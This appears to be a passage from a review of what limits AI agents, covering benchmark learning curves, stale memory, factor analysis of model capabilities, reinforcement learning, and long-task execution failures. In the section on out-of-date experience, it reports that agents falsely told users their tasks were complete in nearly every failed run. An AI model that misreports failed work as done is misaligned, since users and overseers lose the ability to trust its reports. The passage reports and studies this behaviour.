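Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. The researchers derive the curve by assuming that each solved part of a task helps with the parts next to it. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x(1 − x), so it is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when little is left. They also assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the time needed, which is why the curve depends on the logarithm of time.

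The curve fits very closely, and when fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicts the rest of the twelve hours to within about a point. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. A run's best score so far also can't fall, so an average of these scores looks smoother than the individual runs.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, reached 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. With β set to 1, the curve fits all six of the model's published scores to within a quarter of a point, with a ceiling of about 55 and a midpoint of about 50 minutes. By that fit, another twelve hours would add less than two points. The researchers warn that the ceiling describes the period they measured and isn't an absolute bound. They don't report a matching curve for people, who may also slow down.

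A best score could rise through luck over many attempts rather than learning. To test this, the researchers compared one continuous twelve-hour run of Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Part of the difference may come from the files the continuous agent kept, since a half-finished program helps even an agent that has learned nothing. A better test would give a fresh agent the files but not the history of what had failed.

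In a closer comparison, Opus 4.8 had the same access to files and notes at two context lengths. After twelve hours, it scored 4.4 points higher with a context of one million tokens than with 200,000. The files and summaries evidently lacked something useful, as Patel had complained, and the longer context recovered it. This supports the long-context argument for jobs that last about a day.

Newer models also improve faster within a task. On 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). But models that make similar first attempts may still differ in knowledge, and a model that knows more about a field may make better use of the judge's criticism.

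EdgeBench tests only learning within a task. Each run is separate, so an agent can't use what it discovers in one task on the next. Patel's editors, by contrast, became good over hundreds of episodes.

### What agents keep between tasks

The agents of late 2026 do keep conversation histories, notes in memory files, records of past tasks that they can search, and "skills", which are scripts saved for reuse (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Experience Rot*). All of these are supplied knowledge, which the model has to read again each time. For example, when Claude remembers something about a user, it has looked the fact up in a separate database.

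Companies can also adapt the weights to some extent. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google sells this as a service for Gemini. Transformer describes the method as suitable for small updates but not for large changes in skill. The customer normally prepares the training data in advance, so the model doesn't learn from each job as it completes them.

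Cost is another obstacle to lasting changes in the weights. A provider can serve many users at once from a single set of weights. In a later talk for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that running a separate version for one person might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently, but that a large company could share one version among its many agents. If he is right, lasting changes to the weights will reach large companies first.

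Stored notes haven't solved the problem for coding agents. Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, reports that these agents explore the same program again in each new session, while a person stops after a task or two. It also reports that on Continual Learning Bench, a test of learning from experience, keeping earlier material in the context still worked better than more elaborate memory systems.

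Researchers are working on models that change their own weights. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates itself when it receives surprising input, and its Nested Learning method makes some layers of a network change faster than others. The model built with Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and its tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and he has founded a company to cure it. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026, but the ImprintBench paper that year still described deployed language models as "mostly static artifacts".

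### When experience goes out of date

Memory can make an agent perform worse even when it works correctly. Xu and colleagues showed this in 12,624 runs with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. They built two versions each of a calendar, a task list and a mail client, with one detail changed between versions. For instance, the field for meeting invitees was "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task successfully, then received a similar one on either the same version or the other. Other agents did only the final task.

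The change caused no error message, because a service still accepted a request in the old form and ignored any part it didn't recognise. An agent that wrote "attendees" after the change got the usual confirmation, but the calendar stored a meeting with no attendees.

| Documentation available to the agent | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (a number's range but not its meaning) | 63% | 100% | 23% |
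| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With complete documentation, the agents could have looked up the correct form. In some runs, the tool definition they were given already listed the new field, and they still succeeded only 49% of the time. Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation named the fields, but experienced agents searched first in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. Experienced agents also told the user that the job was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

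The agents remembered their earlier success, so storage didn't fail. They didn't check whether the memory still applied, which is closer to a failure of cognitive control. People make similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues mention the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. But a person who schedules an empty meeting finds out when nobody comes, while the runs ended before the agents could learn from any such consequence.

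The researchers designed the services to fail silently, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Real services can fail silently too. In a study the researchers cite, four of five commercial interfaces ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. Whether experience helps depends on how often tools change. With incomplete documentation, it raises success from 63% to 100% if the tool is the same and lowers it to 23% if the tool has changed. An agent would therefore do better with its memory unless the tool had changed in more than about 48% of cases. With complete documentation, experience adds at most 12 points if the tool is the same and subtracts at least 39 if it has changed, so it can be a net loss even when changes are much rarer.

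The problem appeared in every form of memory that Xu and colleagues tested, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. Telling the agent that the service had been updated barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it was next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Making the agent check the stored result after each change worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

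## The view that no single ability is the limit

Many of the failures described so far fit more than one view. For example, an agent that trusts an out-of-date memory could have a problem with learning or with control. Some researchers conclude that dividing abilities into knowledge, communication and control is misleading. They argue that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, as if they differed mainly in one general ability. They also argue that abilities improve where a model can practise and get a reliable reward, so it would be more useful to ask which tasks lack good training than which ability a model lacks.

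### How factor analysis works

In *Benchmark correlations*, the research organisation Epoch AI compares models' rankings across the benchmarks it tracks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agree nearly as well as benchmarks from the same field.

Factor analysis looks for the smallest number of underlying quantities that would produce such a pattern. Take four invented models and three tests:

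| Model | Facts | Planning | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 23 | 37 |
| B | 60 | 27 | 53 |
| C | 70 | 37 | 63 |
| D | 80 | 53 | 67 |

Once each test's average (65, 35 and 55) is subtracted, a single number per model accounts for most of what remains: A is 15 points below average, B is 5 below, C is 5 above and D is 15 above. The rest follows a second pattern, in which A and D score three points higher on planning and three points lower on dialogue than expected from their general level, and B and C do the reverse. The general level accounts for 95% of the variance (the squared differences from the averages) and the second pattern for 5%. Researchers call these patterns factors or components, depending on which of two closely related methods they use.

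### One large factor and a small remainder

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a general factor in human test scores. It typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance among people. Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the figure for language models at 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than a single factor did. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and the right set for AI may be different.

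In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) again found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They suspected that these benchmarks all measure much the same thing, so they built another one, NeuroCognition, from three psychological tests. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen a box that was empty. The third is the card-sorting test. Ten models, mostly from 2025, took all three tests with both text and images, and up to eleven people provided a comparison. The models could see all their previous moves, so they didn't have to remember them.

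When the tests were given as text, the best models matched or exceeded the people on all three, including card sorting, where the open-weight models of 2024 did little better than chance. With images, most models did much worse. On one version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 with images and text, although the text described only what the images showed.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember where they have looked, whereas models struggle to work with information they already have. Misreading the images would also explain much of the result. The researchers count reopening an empty box as a failure to track the state of the game, but a model that misread an earlier image would make the same mistake.

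A model's average on NeuroCognition correlated strongly with its average on eleven standard benchmarks (0.86). Raven's matrices with images were an exception, as scores on them had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09) but a high one with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (0.87). There may therefore be an ability to reason about unfamiliar images that the general factor misses. The evidence is thin, because only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores. With ten models at most, a measured correlation of 0.09 is also compatible with a true one from about −0.6 to 0.7.

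Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks at what the general component leaves unexplained in a different set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The general component captured about half the variance, and a second component was of only borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on the second if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may therefore reflect what Anthropic chose to train for more than any natural division between abilities. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which can make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

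In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger general factor, which explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five older benchmarks. The second component, which explained 7%, separated school arithmetic and short programs from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. When Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative. He takes this as a sign that the general factor had been hiding specialisation.

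The method produces most of those negative correlations. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that sum to about zero for each model. When one remainder is high, the others must be low on average, so the ten correlations must average about −1/4, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The correlations that stayed clearly positive, between arithmetic and programming and between competition mathematics and graduate science, are more informative.

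Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Strong models had also come close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation in scores to correlate.

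None of these second components matches the division between knowledge, communication and control. Similarly, in CogBattery, knowing that two tasks were both labeled "cognitive control" didn't help predict a model's scores. This is a reason to doubt that the labels describe how current models differ.

### What a general factor leaves open

Some models might do better on everything because they are newer and larger. Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, adjusted for size instead, and the average correlation between 19 tasks in a large sample of open models fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the general factor remains after each adjustment. But neither date nor size measures the quality of a model's training data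 or how much further training it received, and these could also raise many scores together.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. In his own data, the usual method gave one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. His preferred method, which adjusts for size and rescales the scores, gave two factors that explained 41% and 36%. But rescaling alone produced almost the same two factors, so it seems to have been the rescaling that split the dominant factor. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how one treats the scores.

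Even a real general factor wouldn't prove that there is a single mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate merely because they draw on some of the same skills. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated, equally important skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A factor analysis would find a general factor even though no general ability exists.

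Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of its results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers supply them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

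In the deep world, no one can improve planning while holding the other abilities fixed, so the question of which ability is the bottleneck has no answer. In the contingent world, one ability is the bottleneck at any given time, but which one changes whenever developers shift their effort.

Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all models share, because it starts by subtracting each test's average. If every model in the invented table lost another 20 points on planning, the factors would be the same. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. A test on which every model scores zero has no variance, so the analysis would have to leave it out, even if poor memory kept all the models from doing a job. People who think that control or memory is the limit can therefore accept every result in this literature.

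### Training on tasks with a reliable check

The argument from training starts with how developers now improve agents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from attempts at checkable tasks:

1. The developer builds an environment, such as a copy of a program with a feature missing, and a checker, such as a set of tests that the finished feature has to pass.
2. Many copies of the agent attempt the task, each in an identical copy of the environment. Their attempts differ because a model picks its words partly at random.
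3. The checker scores each attempt, for example with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that actions from attempts with above-average scores become more likely and actions from the rest become less likely.
5. The updated model tries again, on this task and on thousands of others.

Suppose that an agent runs the program before declaring the job done in 30% of its attempts. It succeeds in 40% of those and in 10% of the others. The average score is

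0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.19.

Attempts with a final check score 0.21 above the average and those without score 0.09 below it, so the training makes checking more common. Nobody had to label the checks as good or tell the model to check. The same process can reward an agent for rereading its goal or giving up on a failing approach, skills that rarely appear in ordinary text. Because this training changes only the network's weights, planning and control could improve without a new architecture.

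This kind of training has limits. A task that every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, because no attempt scores above the average. A single score for a long attempt doesn't show which action earned it, so the method needs many attempts. The model also learns only what the checker rewards. If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. This may be why models trained to reason were often worse than ordinary ones at declining unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench.

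The best evidence that such training accounts for recent progress would be a series of models that differ only in that training. SemiAnalysis, an outside analyst, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from later training, chiefly reinforcement learning. If so, reasoning improved greatly over that period without a new architecture or base model.

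The card-sorting results are consistent with this view. Models from 2024 failed at card sorting and some models from 2025 reached the human range, although the two studies used different scoring and the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. In a closer comparison by De Langis and colleagues, training a Llama model to reason made it better at ignoring distracting letters but worse at sorting cards.

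### Whether trained skills spread

Dwarkesh Patel sets out the optimists' case in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem despite errors and ambiguity. Models need, by Patel's estimate, about a million times as many examples as people, but this doesn't matter much to the optimists because a company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Within a session, models already learn quickly from what they read, and more training seems to make them better at it.

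Dario Amodei has defended a version of this view. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary on LessWrong, reports that when faced with the objection that models which need checkable tasks can't be general, he said there was plenty of generalisation beyond such tasks. The summary itself adds that models often work well outside the tasks they trained on, though less well than on those tasks, and that many tasks without a quick check have checkable parts.

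Patel replies with his argument about spending. If training in other environments gave a model general skills, nobody would need to buy a separate one for Excel. He makes the same point about robots in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

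One answer to Patel is that the companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also points out that such a researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, which the companies are training models to do. But the companies also have products to sell, and customers who want slides this year won't wait for general skills to emerge. The companies' spending on specific training shows that it pays now, but is weaker evidence of how well the resulting skills transfer to other tasks. Epoch AI notes that companies could be buying all these training environments even if the skills transferred very well.

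Patel's later post has a better argument. Models have improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether they completed a task such as ordering an item. He thinks one reason is that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of common websites and applications. Nobody can make such a copy of an election, a court case or a market for rockets. An attempt to win one takes months or years, and nobody can replay it with a single decision changed.

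If skills spread easily from coding to everything else, computer use shouldn't have needed its own copies. Patel admits that the slow progress also has other causes, including a shortage of good visual data, and NeuroCognition found a similar weakness with images. The gap between coding and computer use is therefore partly due to the models' weakness at processing visual information.

Patel also cites a remark by Amodei that models may get worse when their inputs are longer than those they were trained on. He takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because handling a longer text and carrying out a longer project are different problems.

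A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, leaving one field out of the first copy's training, and compare them in that field. If the first copy nearly matched the second, skills would have spread to that field from the others. The TurnWise experiment came close to this on a small scale, since training Olmo 3 only on single questions also made it much better in conversations. But conversation is similar to answering questions, and the training rewarded preferred answers rather than checkable results.

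Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models because they don't know what the models were trained on. Epoch AI suggests checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability, but it's hard to know what would be unusual without knowing the training data. Epoch AI adds that weak generalisation needn't stop progress. Companies could keep raising scores on every benchmark as long as they could afford the data and computing power, but they would have to pay for each improvement separately.

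### The architectural objection

Patel wants a different way of learning but doubts that the architecture is the main obstacle to it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions, and that it should plan by comparing those predictions. A language model produces one token after another, and LeCun doesn't think that training it with more text or more rewards will give it an adequate substitute for this kind of planning.

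He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes this way. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error that couldn't be corrected, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. This simple prediction has failed. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning often do better than models that answer at once, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still raising its scores on EdgeBench after twelve hours of work. These systems can correct their mistakes. Correction may still fail where an agent gets no feedback, and errors could then accumulate as predicted over long stretches of work.

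The claim about world models has held up better. Models current in September 2026 were still poor at looking ahead in the World Agent study. To show that training can't supply this ability, one would have to train a language model on prediction in many simulated worlds and test it in a new one. LeCun's view implies that it would do much worse than a system with a built-in world model, even with the same data and computing power. But the best predictors in the World Agent study were not the best at keeping the world running, so even a real deficit in prediction might not be what limits the strongest systems.

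The AI researcher François Chollet raised a related objection in 2019, which Krakauer summarises. Benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the model any general ability to reason. If so, models should do badly at tasks they could not have practised, such as a game whose rules are new to them. This is a good test only if the sceptic accepts beforehand that the game is new. Otherwise, the sceptic can attribute any success to something similar in the training data.

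Sceptics also have to specify what counts as a language model. Today's agents run programs, search the web and keep files, and some experimental networks contain memory modules that change as they work. If such a system planned as well as a person, LeCun could attribute its success to the additions, while his opponents could reply that a language model had learned to use them. To make a prediction that would settle the dispute, sceptics have to name the task, the practice allowed and the additions that would mean the system was no longer a language model.

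## Do models still fail when given the knowledge and the plan?

On most of the tasks described so far, an agent could lack several things at once. A more direct test is to give the model the facts and the plan, so it only has to carry out the steps. If it still fails, the cause is probably execution. Researchers have run this test mainly on puzzles and arithmetic, and mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

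### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, a model completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. LeCun's argument about tokens uses the same formula. For an accurate model, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. A test of single steps would show this as a rise from 99% to 99.5%, which looks like stagnation. The length also depends on how reliable the work has to be. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps but a 95% chance of finishing only five.

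Real errors aren't independent. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and makes one on 2% of the steps in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks instead of the 50% expected if errors were independent. At 690 steps it still completes half of them, while independent errors would leave about one in a thousand. Success on long tasks may therefore depend less on the average error rate than on how many tasks contain something the model can't do.

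Self-correction changes the result even more. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking, which is part of cognitive control, can therefore extend the tasks a model can complete as much as making fewer mistakes can. But the checks can also fail, and some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong client, can't be undone.

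*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical study of models that learn from examples in their prompt, finds that a constant error rate per step can't in general support ever longer tasks, because the allowed error has to shrink in proportion as the number of steps grows. A longer plan can still have a better guarantee of success than a shorter one. If a planner replaces a step that succeeds 95% of the time with three that each succeed 99% of the time, the chance of success rises to about 97%. Planning and execution are therefore not completely separate, since a good plan has to use steps that the model can carry out.

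### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that supplies both the knowledge and the plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one or more of these words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "house" stands for 12 and "river" for −30, a model given these words in consecutive turns should answer 12 and then −18. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs, and the words given in each turn determine the next step.

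The researchers gave seven open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have happened only by turn 69. Failing by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no more knowledge of them, which suggests that not every benefit of size comes from storing more facts.

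Sinha and colleagues then examined why accuracy fell. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect, but smaller ones had declined, so length alone caused part of the drop. All these models did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

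Self-conditioning can't explain why the runs failed so early, because a run counts as failed from its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to copy. Self-conditioning matters more for an agent that could recover, because one error makes others more likely just when the agent needs to be accurate. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in published traces of failed agents and estimated that it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. These estimates are based on short descriptions of each failure. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its earlier behaviour, or it may have no better idea.

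The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, which did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training may have taught them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Deleting old turns also helped a model without this training, though this is possible only because the task depends on just the latest total. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

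The researchers also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The error rates below are what the compounding formula implies for those lengths:

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | at most 6 words | at least 1 in 27 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
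| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Sampling many answers from a model and taking the most common one helped much less than reasoning did, even with the same amount of computation. Execution was therefore a severe limit for models that answered without reasoning first, but a much weaker one for the best reasoning model of 2025.

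One weakness of this test is that a model can add up parts of the list separately instead of working in order. The researchers therefore repeated it with multiplying chains of two-by-two matrices, where each step is also harder. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and reasoning again made much longer chains possible. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent chooses among many actions and several plans may work. *LongCoT*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closer to such work. Its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic consist of steps that frontier models can manage individually, but a solution can take hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The model has to organise the steps itself, so a failure could come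 from planning or execution.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes lie on one of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

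2ⁿ − 1

moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A short rule generates all of them, so the puzzle gets much longer without requiring a new idea.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the prompt included the algorithm, so that the models only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

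Supplying the algorithm may have added nothing because it appears in many textbooks and the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to change sides, and the algorithm didn't help there either. Whether or not they already knew the algorithm, the models had the plan and failed to carry it out.

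A constant error rate per move doesn't explain such a sudden collapse. If Claude solved five disks 95% of the time, that rate would let it solve eight about 66% of the time, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost all wrong from eight disks on. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten. If the model was following that solution, it failed on moves it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle, so the difficulty wasn't in the moves themselves.

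### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with Claude Opus, objected that the models ran out of output space. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution with twelve disks but not thirteen. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at around thirteen disks and treated this as the point where the models failed. But the models failed at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. He suggests that they stopped early by choice, and cites an output from someone else's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

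This may explain some unfinished answers, but it can't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal or mistaken move usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 with eight. They have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They also showed that random word choice wasn't the main cause of the errors by testing at zero temperature, where a model always picks its most likely next token. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at that setting.

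The critics were right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's version gave the larger groups a boat with three places. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size, but the original study marked models as wrong for failing to solve these cases. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the smaller groups, and point out that most models already failed with three pairs. That solution takes only eleven crossings, so output limits don't explain the failure. But the models had to find the plan themselves, so the result doesn't show whether they can carry out a plan they are given.

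Lawsen changed the question, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They wrote one with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. This is the knowing-doing gap between writing an algorithm and carrying it out. The models may have remembered the program, so the result doesn't show that they could have devised the algorithm.

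Khan and colleagues let models run the programs they wrote. Without this ability, o4-mini declared some solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". With it, the model solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first strategy was wrong, but it discovered this by simulating the crossings and switched to another. GPT-4o, with the same tool, also chose a bad strategy but didn't notice and presented an invalid solution. Both models could now execute their plans perfectly, but they differed in whether they checked the plan and abandoned it when it was wrong. The comparison involves only two models on one large puzzle, but it shows how a new bottleneck can appear once a tool has removed the old one.

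Apple's team deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model to a student who objects to solving integrals by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

### Written reasoning against a solver

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much such tools help. Their main puzzle gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that puts the list in a given order. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that stand in the wrong order always works, so the planning is easy and the main difficulty is keeping track of the list. The researchers tested twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.5. On puzzles that required more than 20 swaps, written reasoning succeeded in 17–42% of cases and access to a solver in 76–94%. The table gives the results for three of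 the models:

| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (written reasoning) | 18.4% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| Encouragement to reason at greater length | 19.0% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| The number of swaps required | 22.1% | 34.2% | 41.3% |
| An exact solver | 78.3% | 89.7% | 93.6% |

The solver searches for the answer, so it does both the planning and the execution. The model only has to pass the problem on correctly and copy the result, and its remaining failures came from mistakes in those two steps. Guo and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on what tools can add, because real tools are less reliable and an agent has to choose among them. One of the researchers works for two AI companies that might profit from such tools, though the companies didn't fund the study.

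The study's title refers to the number of swaps at which a model's success falls to 50%, which was between 19 and 31. The researchers explain it by an error rate that rises during the task. For GPT-4o, their formula gives

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001d.

At a constant error rate of 2% per step, the model's accuracy would fall to 50% after about 35 steps, and the formula's growing second term shortens this to 22. These numbers are estimates based on the overall decline in accuracy rather than on measured errors at each step, so the formula describes the decline but doesn't establish its cause.

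They think the cause is the transformer architecture, whose attention to earlier steps becomes more diffuse as the text grows. Their main evidence is that training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions improved its score by only 0.9 points. But a result from one small model trained by imitation is weak evidence of what a larger one could learn by trial and reward. O3-mini also lasted longer than the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers attribute to the way it searches while reasoning. If a strategy can lengthen the horizon, the architecture doesn't determine its length. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so their true limits were probably higher.

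### Whether a deficit that a tool removes is still a bottleneck

As with GPT-5 and its program for the Stroop test, an agent that has a solver and always uses it when needed would gain almost nothing on the swapping puzzles from getting better at keeping track of the puzzle without tools. The model would still be weak at execution without tools, but that weakness would no longer limit the agent.

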